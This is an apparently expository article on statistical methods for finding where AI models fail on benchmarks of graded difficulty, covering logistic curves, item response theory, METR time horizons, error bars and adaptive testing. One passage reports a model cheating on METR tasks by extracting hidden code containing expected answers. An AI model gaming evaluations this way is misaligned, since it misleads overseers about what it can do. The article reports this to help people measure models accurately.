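This model scores 10 points lower on single letters in curves than on single letters on the grid. On the grid, its score drops 18 points from one letter to three, but bundling accounts for 17 of those points, so the model has almost no trouble arranging the letters. With curves, its three-letter score is 21 points below what bundling predicts. The model's main weakness is combining shapes in continuous space, although it does fairly well at combining shapes on the grid and at handling single shapes in continuous space.

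The score for three letters on the grid shows that the model can combine parts. A simple ladder from one grid letter to one curved letter to three curved letters would have skipped that level. It would have shown 90%, 80% and 30%, and most readers would have concluded that the model can't combine parts.

The design still has a flaw, because the curve condition changes both the allowed positions and the shape of the strokes. Letters such as K and M help separate the two, since they need no bends. If they also become harder to draw off the grid, free positions are at least part of the problem.

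The same stroke lists could also be used to test recognition. The model would pick each letter from a fixed list of 20, which keeps its chance of guessing correctly at 5% as long as the testers score each letter separately.

The redesign loses the cat and the clock. Drawing them requires knowing what they look like, which a benchmark of letters can't test. A designer could test objects separately, with easy and hard versions, instead of making them the top level of this benchmark.

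### When a mixed scale is justified

One objection to changing only one demand between levels is that real tasks change several at once. A larger software project usually has more files, vaguer instructions and longer chains of work than a small one, so a test that increased only the number of files would resemble few real projects.

Raising one demand alone is also hard. Zhou and colleagues rated the items in several benchmarks that have an easier and a harder version. The harder part of GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, demanded more specialised knowledge but no more reasoning. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, demanded more reasoning, but its problems were also slightly longer and less familiar. Zhou and colleagues found only a few items that demanded a lot of reasoning and little else, and they describe such items as challenging to design.

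The levels in *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) differ in the kind of task. Axiomatic tasks require exact facts about a shape, constructive tasks require building an object that meets several conditions, and planning tasks require a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

| Level | Items | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
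| Axiomatic | 75 | 49.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Constructive | 171 | 30.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Planning | 39 | 27.5% | 39.0% | 50.0% |

All three models' scores follow the intended order of difficulty, even when the models can run code and search the web. Vira and Harris take this as a sign that the difficulty really rises. They may be right, but the scoring also varies, with half of the 22 tasks marked pass or fail and the others giving at least some partial credit. GPT-5.2's average also dropped to 50% on planning, but this doesn't show that it struggles with planning itself. It scored 100% on shaping land so that rainwater collects in the right places and 0% on levelling terrain.

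A mixed scale is justified when it is used to predict results on work with the same mix of demands. A company could sort its past support requests into routine, difficult and specialist cases, test a model on samples of each and use the results to decide which new requests to send to staff. It doesn't need to know why the model fails on specialist cases, provided new ones resemble the old ones and it marks all three groups to the same standard. But to improve the model, the company has to find out whether length, vagueness or the need for rare knowledge causes the failures. To do that, it needs versions of the same request that differ in only one of these ways at a time.

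## How is the point of failure calculated?

A tester with well-matched levels gets one success rate for each level and still has to turn those rates into a failure point. The answer depends on the rule. Suppose an invented model has these results on a benchmark with six levels:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 95% | 82% | 45% | 12% | 2% |

Five reasonable rules give five different answers:

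| Rule | Failure point |
|---|---|
| Success falls to 90%, by interpolation | about 2.4 |
| Success falls to 50%, by interpolation | about 3.9 |
| Steepest fall between neighbouring levels | between 3 and 4 |
| First level with success below 80% | 4 |
| First level with success near zero (below 5%) | 6 |

Interpolation draws a straight line between two neighbouring results. From level 3 to level 4, success drops by 37 points, from 82% to 45%. The line reaches 50% after 32 of those 37 points, or 0.86 of the way, so the 50% point is at about level 3.9. Between levels 2 and 3, where success drops from 95% to 82%, the same calculation puts the 90% point at 2 + 5/13, or about level 2.4.

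An interpolated value is useful for comparing models, but there may be no item at that difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle can't have 3.9 disks, for example. Using the first level where the model scores below 80% avoids fractions, but a small change in score can move the failure point by a whole level. If the model had scored 79% at level 3 instead of 82%, its failure point would move from 4 to 3, while the interpolated 80% point would move only from 3.05 to 2.94.

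The point of failure can also be placed at the steepest fall in accuracy, which requires no threshold. One study of puzzles defines a collapse in accuracy this way. But this method can be just as unstable. Accuracy drops 33 points from level 4 to level 5, almost as much as from level 3 to level 4. If accuracy at level 4 were 48% instead of 45%, the steepest fall would be between levels 4 and 5, while the 50% point would still be about 3.9.

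All five rules work best when success falls steadily as difficulty rises. If the model scored 78% at level 2 and 85% at level 3, the rule that picks the first level below 80% would put the failure point at level 2, even though the model passes level 3. A single failure point would then be misleading, so the tester should publish the whole curve.

### Location and slope

Interpolation uses only the two results on either side of the threshold. Testers can use all the results by fitting a curve, most often the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

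*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*s*(*x* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of success at difficulty *x*. The location, *m*, is the difficulty at which that chance is 50%. The slope, *s*, determines how quickly the chance of success falls near *m*. Each extra level of difficulty multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e<sup>−*s*</sup>.

If the invented model made the same number of attempts at every level, the best-fitting curve has a location of about 3.8 and a slope of about 1.65, so each level cuts the odds to roughly a fifth. The difficulty at which success falls to any rate *p* is

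*x*<sub>*p*</sub> = *m* − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *s*

For 90%, this gives about 2.5, close to the 2.4 from interpolation.

Two models can have the same location and very different slopes. Models C and D below both have a 50% point of 4, but C's slope is 2 and D's is 0.7.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Model D | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

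Someone who needs nine correct answers in ten can use model C at levels 1 and 2 but can't use model D at any level. For the hardest items, though, D might be preferred by someone who can easily check answers and try again. The 50% point alone doesn't distinguish between the two models, so testers should also report the slope or a second point, such as the 80% or 90% point.

### Estimating difficulty from the results

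The logistic curve needs a difficulty for every item before the fitting starts. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulties from the results instead. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, a model of ability *θ* solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, so a model's ability is the difficulty at which it fails half the time. The chance of success is 73% on an item one unit easier and 27% on an item one unit harder.

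"One-parameter" means that a single number describes each item. Every success curve has the same slope, so the method can't represent both model C and model D. A common extension gives each item its own slope, so some items can separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

As the *EIP* results showed, the scale also depends on which models take the test. This is partly because the formula uses only the difference between *θ* and *b*, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Testers therefore have to set the zero by convention, for example at the average ability of their models. If they later add several stronger models, an older model's ability might drop from 1 to 0 even though its answers haven't changed.

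That shift is harmless if everyone knows about it, because all the older models move together. Changes in the relative positions of items matter more. An item that every model solves, or that none does, has no finite difficulty under this method, but adding one very weak or very strong model can give it one. Zhou and colleagues point out that ordinary IRT also can't predict success on a new item, because the item has no difficulty estimate until some models have been tested on it.

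The choice of items can reverse a ranking. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the ADeLe Team (Zhou and colleagues) describes it as an application of standard item response theory. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

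### Rating what each item demands

Zhou and colleagues fixed their 18 scales before testing any model. Each scale in their method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), has a rubric for rating how much of one ability an item demands. Ratings run from 0 for none to 5+ for very high, with three example items at every level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each item also gets a separate score from 0 to 100 for how hard its answer is to guess.

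In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, the solver has to realise that Sally doesn't know about the move. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A given level is intended to mean about the same on every scale. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10<sup>*l* − 1</sup> can solve an item at level *l*, or one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Checking these proportions is left to future work, so the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

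GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then attempted the items. Their overall success rates ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, a small, old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate at each level of that scale. At each level, they keep only items whose other demands are no higher than that level, because a wrong answer to an item that needs level 3 science and level 5 logic may be due to the logic. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

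For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. A chart by the ADeLe Team shows 57 of them at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The fitted curve crosses 50% at 4.3, which is the model's ability on this scale.

The model solved 62% of the 3,785 items. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the test included 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. These figures also give a rough idea of the curve, since they imply that the model solved fewer than 40% of the items at level 5 and at least 56% at level 4.

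This example shows that the ability score doesn't depend on how many items each level has, but the score could still depend on which items are used. If a tester replaced the level 4 science items with others that also needed level 4 arithmetic, the new items would pass the filter. The model might solve fewer of them because of the arithmetic, and its measured knowledge of science would then fall.

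The fit also includes an invented data point, with zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. This point makes little difference when success is already falling steeply, because the curve would be close to zero by level 20 without it. It matters more for the strongest models, which still solved many items at level 5. Some of their estimated abilities are above 5, where the benchmark has no separate levels, so those values are extrapolations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has very few good items at level 5 and above, and newer models will make this shortage worse.

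### Why tests of reasoning disagree

Zhou and colleagues use these scales to support the argument that both sides in the dispute over AI reasoning were partly right. One of their examples is a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a smaller model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its abilities are 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for forming and applying new concepts. Its scores on four tests that supposedly measure reasoning are very different:

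| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

A typical GSM8K problem demands only 2, 1 and 0 on the three scales, far below the model's abilities. Problems in OlymMATH Hard demand around 4 and sometimes 5. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would conclude that the model reasons well if it was GSM8K, or hardly at all if it was OlymMATH Hard. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model does slightly worse on it because the questions also require specialised knowledge.

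This convincingly explains the order of the scores, but not their exact size. A model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 should solve about half of the items at level 4, yet it solved only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, probably because these problems make several high demands at once. If the model had an even chance of meeting each of three independent demands, it would solve one problem in eight, or 12.5%. Real demands aren't independent, but the example shows why a 50% point on one scale can't predict success on an item that is hard in several ways.

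Zhou and colleagues therefore use all the ratings together to predict whether a model will solve an item. For each model, they trained a statistical program that estimates the chance of success from the item's 18 demands and its guessability. They then tested how often the program gives a higher chance to a solved item than to an unsolved one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new ones.

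Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to be the 0.88 that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but this score isn't the share of correct predictions. The score for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

The predictions are good evidence that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty. They are weaker evidence for the 18 ability scores, because the program learns from the ratings and a model's past results without using those scores.

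### Can a language model rate difficulty?

Using GPT-4o as the rater made it practical to collect almost 290,000 ratings, but GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the LeetCode problems inaccurately. It probably rates more accurately with the ADeLe rubrics, because they are more specific than a single label for overall difficulty and include examples at each level.

To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items, three to an item, and settled larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues treat anything above 0.7 as good. But on a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83 by the usual formula. GPT-4o's ratings could therefore often be a level off, which matters for an ability reported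 to one decimal place. Such random errors also mix up neighbouring levels and make success curves look flatter than they are.

All five people co-wrote the study, so the check doesn't show whether outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. Some of their disagreements came from gaps in their knowledge of difficult subjects.

GPT-4o also had several roles. It rated the demands, helped to remove faulty items, marked answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. Its results were the easiest to predict. The ratings probably aren't the main reason, because Zhou and colleagues found the same with two other prediction methods that didn't use them. Another possible cause is that the researchers discarded about 12% of the items because the two markers didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

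Changing the rater is a better test. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's, and its ratings predicted success about as well. A much smaller Llama model reached 0.74, and the predictions based on its ratings were moderately worse. The method therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular, though different language models could make the same mistakes.

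A rubric that predicts well may not measure the ability it is named after. Ratings for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with ratings for logical reasoning and for critical thinking, so when a model fails, we often can't tell which of these demands it couldn't meet.

### Measuring difficulty in working time

METR measures difficulty in human working time instead of ratings. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current method, Time Horizon 1.1. The tasks are mostly computer-markable problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks,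 METR relies on experts' estimates.

Models attempt each task several times and either pass or fail. METR fits a logistic curve for each model using the logarithm of the human time, which means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. In a note from March 2026, METR gives the formula, which is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *β* is the slope, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model has an even chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

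The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes according to METR's figures, and the gap between the two corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. A user who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore needs tasks about a tenth as long. The gap was similar for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's earlier set of tasks, where its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon, according to The Decoder, was 27 minutes. For models up to early 2025, the gap was only about fivefold.

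At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group.

### Two horizons from one curve

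The 50% and 80% horizons are both calculated from the same two numbers, *h* and *β*. METR explained in January 2026 that better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. In a test with Opus 4.6, METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and changed nothing else. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

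This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and the curve can only fit these failures by becoming flatter. A flatter curve falls below 80% sooner and also stretches further to the right, where METR has few long tasks to constrain it. Once METR removed the failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

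Fitting other curves that METR considers reasonable lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique, refits the data with a form of item response theory and argues that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

Failures on long tasks can instead lower the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and these failures lowered the whole curve. Interpolating between the two groups would have put the 50% point well above an hour.

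The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in a set probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR considers the correction very uncertain.

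As with IRT, the result also depends on which tasks are included. Excluding the public tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. When METR introduced the current set in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed what was being estimated.

### When the failure point lies beyond the test

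By mid-2026, the best models had outgrown this set of tasks. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with it. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
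| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and even the first has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The standard rule makes sense for measuring whether the model can do the work as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

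In the same month, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In such cases, a tester can report only that the failure point lies beyond the range of the test. Fitting a curve would still produce an estimate, but it would depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

METR has since added harder tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations,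 METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

These results fit an objection by the ADeLe Team, which calls the time horizon simple, "or simplistic", because it uses only one dimension. ADeLe also rates how long an item takes a person, but only as one of 18 scales. If designing an evaluation and fixing a program both take a person a day, METR's scale rates them as equally difficult, even if a model can do only one of them.

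## How many questions and levels are needed to locate it?

A failure point is only as precise as the success rates used to locate it, and testers often measure those rates on a few dozen items. *LTD-Bench*, which has 36 recognition items per level, describes its dataset as relatively small. Testers usually want the model's true rate, which is the share it would solve given an unlimited supply of new items of the same kind. The score on 36 items is an estimate of that rate.

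### What 36 items can show

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate may be. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

| Model and level | Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Easy | 25 of 36 | 69% | 53% to 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Normal | 28 of 36 | 78% | 62% to 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Easy | 13 of 36 | 36% | 22% to 52% |
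| DeepSeek-V3, Normal | 23 of 36 | 64% | 48% to 78% |

DeepSeek-R1's rise may well be luck. If the two levels were equally hard for it, a difference of three or more right answers would turn up about half the time. For DeepSeek-V3, a difference of ten or more would turn up only about one time in 40. Its two intervals overlap slightly, but the true rates could be equal only if one score were much too low and the other much too high.

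DeepSeek-V3 also had the largest rise of the seven models, and the largest of several differences tends to look impressive. If the seven tests were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one gap that big would be about 16%.

All seven models did better at Normal than at Easy, but they all answered the same items, so they are not seven independent tests. If they were, and the two levels were equally hard, all seven would differ in the same direction only about once in 64 tries. With shared items, a few Normal questions that happened to have very readable code could raise all seven scores together. The results are good evidence that these 36 Normal items were easier than these 36 Easy ones, and weaker evidence that new items made in the same way would show the same difference.

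*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, has 58 Easy, 58 Intermediate and 34 Advanced templates. All eleven models scored lower on Advanced than on Easy, by 0.6 to 18.1 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant for only one model on the main test and for four on a second test.

### Error bars for small levels

The textbook 95% interval for a score *p* on *n* items is

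*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges AI researchers to report the square-root term, called the standard error, next to every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that error bars are necessary but object to using this formula for small benchmarks. At a score of 0% or 100%, the formula gives an interval with no width, as if the result were certain.

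A model that fails all 25 items at a level may still be able to solve some items of that difficulty. A model with a true success rate of 11% would fail all 25 about 5% of the time (0.89<sup>25</sup>). To rule out a 1% success rate with the same confidence, a tester would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table above uses:

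[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

In their simulations, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even with very small samples. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Miller relies on having many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook formula when there are thousands. But dividing a benchmark into levels turns one large test into several small ones, so the objection about small samples applies to most graded benchmarks.

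### How many items a level needs

To decide on a number of items, a tester has to choose the smallest drop worth detecting. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rates at two levels are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, with average *a*, each level needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

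| True rates at the two levels | Items needed at each level |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 |
| 80% and 50% | 39 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |

Halving the drop in accuracy to be detected almost quadruples the number of items needed per level. With 36 items per level, a tester can't reliably detect even a fall from 80% to 50%.

Many generated benchmarks use few questions per level. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) generally averages results over 20 random tasks at each difficulty setting. If a model solves 10 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 30% to 70%. Twenty tasks are enough to show that accuracy falls from near-perfect to near-zero, which was the purpose of the study, but not to identify the setting at which it crosses 50%.

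Matching items reduces the number of questions needed. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question, because both models tend to get the same questions wrong and this shared variation cancels out. This also works between levels if each item has a counterpart at the next level, such as a letter K on a grid and a K in curves. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, and so does the number of items needed.

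In an example with two models that have that correlation, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The figure should be about 727, because the calculation reduces the variance by a third, while the example's assumptions imply a reduction of half. Most single levels contain far fewer questions than either number.

### New items or more runs?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the luck of which questions ended up in the test. Running the same items more times reduces only prediction noise, while adding more items reduces both.

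With *n* items and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(*V* + *R*/*K*) / *n*

*V* is the variance in the model's success rate across items, and *R* is the variance between runs of the same item, averaged over all items. Miller works through a case where the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes *R* twice *V*.

| Runs of each item | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | No limit |
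|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left | 100% | 67% | 50% | 44% | 33% |

Doubling the number of items would leave 50% of the variance, compared with 67% for a second run of the same items, which takes the same amount of model use. New items are therefore the better choice whenever the tester can get them. Repeated runs make sense when items are expensive to write.

Repeated runs may help even less than this with real models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same item on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. Even unlimited runs would remove at most 41% of the variance for the model with the lowest correlation and 5% for the model with the highest.

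Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, doesn't solve the problem. *LTD-Bench* set it to 0 for every model, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. Miller's example is a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise choose the right answer 60% of the time always chooses it, and one that would choose it 40% of the time never does. On this test, the variance from run to run disappears, but the variance between items triples. The total is the same as for one run at the normal temperature, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

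Some puzzles have only one item at each difficulty level. The standard Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks, so fifty attempts with seven disks all test the same item. They can show how often the model solves that item, but not how it would do with seven disks in a different starting arrangement.

Problems generated from the same template may also add less information than their number suggests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to produce many variants of school arithmetic problems. Qiu scored a small mathematics model on repeated draws of 100 problems. When each draw had one problem from each of 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained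 the true score only 51% of the time.

Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success. By the standard formula for grouped samples, the 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The effect was much weaker for coding tasks from the same software project. Taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the typical variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. A tester who generates a level should therefore vary the underlying pattern of the items as well as the names and numbers in them.

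### Three levels or twelve?

The tester also has to decide how to divide the items among levels. Suppose puzzles can be generated at difficulty levels from 1 to 12, and a model's success rate follows a logistic curve that crosses 50% at level 7.3, with a slope of 1. The tester has 120 items to use and doesn't know the curve.

With 40 items each at difficulties 2, 6 and 10, the model would score around 100%, 79% and 6%, so the failure point lies between 6 and 10. But without items between those levels, we couldn't tell whether success drops just after 6 or just before 10.

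With ten items at each of the twelve levels, the success rate at any one level is very uncertain. A score of five out of ten has a 95% interval from 24% to 76%, so the tester can't reliably identify the first level below 50%. Fitting one curve to all twelve levels removes much of this uncertainty, because every level's results help to place the curve. The 50% point then has a margin of error of about ±0.6 levels.

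Fitting a curve to the three-level results would give almost the same margin, about ±0.7, but only if success follows a logistic curve. That assumption can be checked with twelve levels but hardly with three. Spreading the levels out also avoids gaps. Sun and colleagues proved that no number of repeated runs can make up for such gaps.

A tester can't fit a curve across levels that differ in kind, because there is no scale for the distance between them. *LTD-Bench*, for example, has three levels that go from a grid to a set of curves to a cat. These levels can only bracket a failure point, and only if they are in the right order.

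Most of the 120 items in either design are far from the difficulty at which the model begins to fail. If they were all at difficulty 7.3, the margin of error would shrink to about ±0.4, but the tester would need to know the failure point in advance to place them there. Adaptive tests approximate this placement by using the model's early answers to choose later items.

### The staircase

Researchers who study perception have long used a simple adaptive method called the staircase. Each item is one step harder than the last after a right answer and one step easier after a wrong one. Here is an invented run on the Tower of Hanoi.

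| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Solved? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The puzzle size switches between rising and falling after attempts 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12. Averaging the sizes at these reversals gives a failure point of about 6.7 disks. Nine of the twelve attempts used puzzles of six to eight disks.

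The staircase settles around a 50% success rate because steps up and steps down balance there. For it to settle around 80%, the step back after a failure has to be four times as large as the step forward after a success, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. If the task gets harder only after two right answers in a row, the staircase settles around 70.7%, the rate at which two successes in a row have a 50% chance (0.707² = 0.5).

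*Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025) used this last rule to test how fast a sound could circle a listener before the listener lost track of its direction. The first step was 15% of the starting speed, and the researchers halved the step after the third and fifth reversals to locate the limit more precisely. Each staircase ended after 12 reversals or 60 trials. One participant made so many mistakes at low speeds that the next speed would have been negative, and the researchers had to discard three of that person's staircases.

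The target rate must be above the guessing rate. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) notes that with two possible answers, a simple staircase targets 50%, the same rate as guessing.

A staircase that levels off may not have reached the limit, either. In the computerised eye test reported in *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions* (2026), the average letter size fell quickly at first and then slowly, which the paper interprets as convergence on the participants' threshold. But only 0.6% of the size changes were increases, whereas a simple staircase hovering around a 50% point would increase the size about as often as it decreased it.

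The staircase's main weakness for language models is that it relies on the levels being correctly ordered by difficulty. On *LTD-Bench*'s recognition items, a right answer at Easy would send most models to nominally harder items that they find easier. The staircase also measures only one point on the curve and gives little information about the slope.

### Adaptive tests for language models

Computerised adaptive testing, which grew up in education, replaces fixed steps with item response theory. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models as follows:

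1. They took the existing results of 102 models and estimated two numbers for every item: its difficulty, and its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.
2. A new model attempts a first item, which is the same for every model.
3. A program estimates the model's ability from all its answers so far.
4. The program picks the unused item with the most information at that ability. Information is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *p* is the model's estimated chance of solving it.
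5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model has used up its allotted number of items, or until the estimate is precise enough.

Among items with equal discrimination, an item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. An item the model would solve 95% of the time gives only about a fifth as much. The final ability estimate is the difficulty at which the model would fail half the time.

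Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. They measured how far the ranks predicted from the results were from the models' actual ranks on a second benchmark of the same ability, and how much scores fluctuated from one saved version to the next. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Items per benchmark | Rank error, random items | Rank error, adaptive | Jumps, random items | Jumps, adaptive |
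|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

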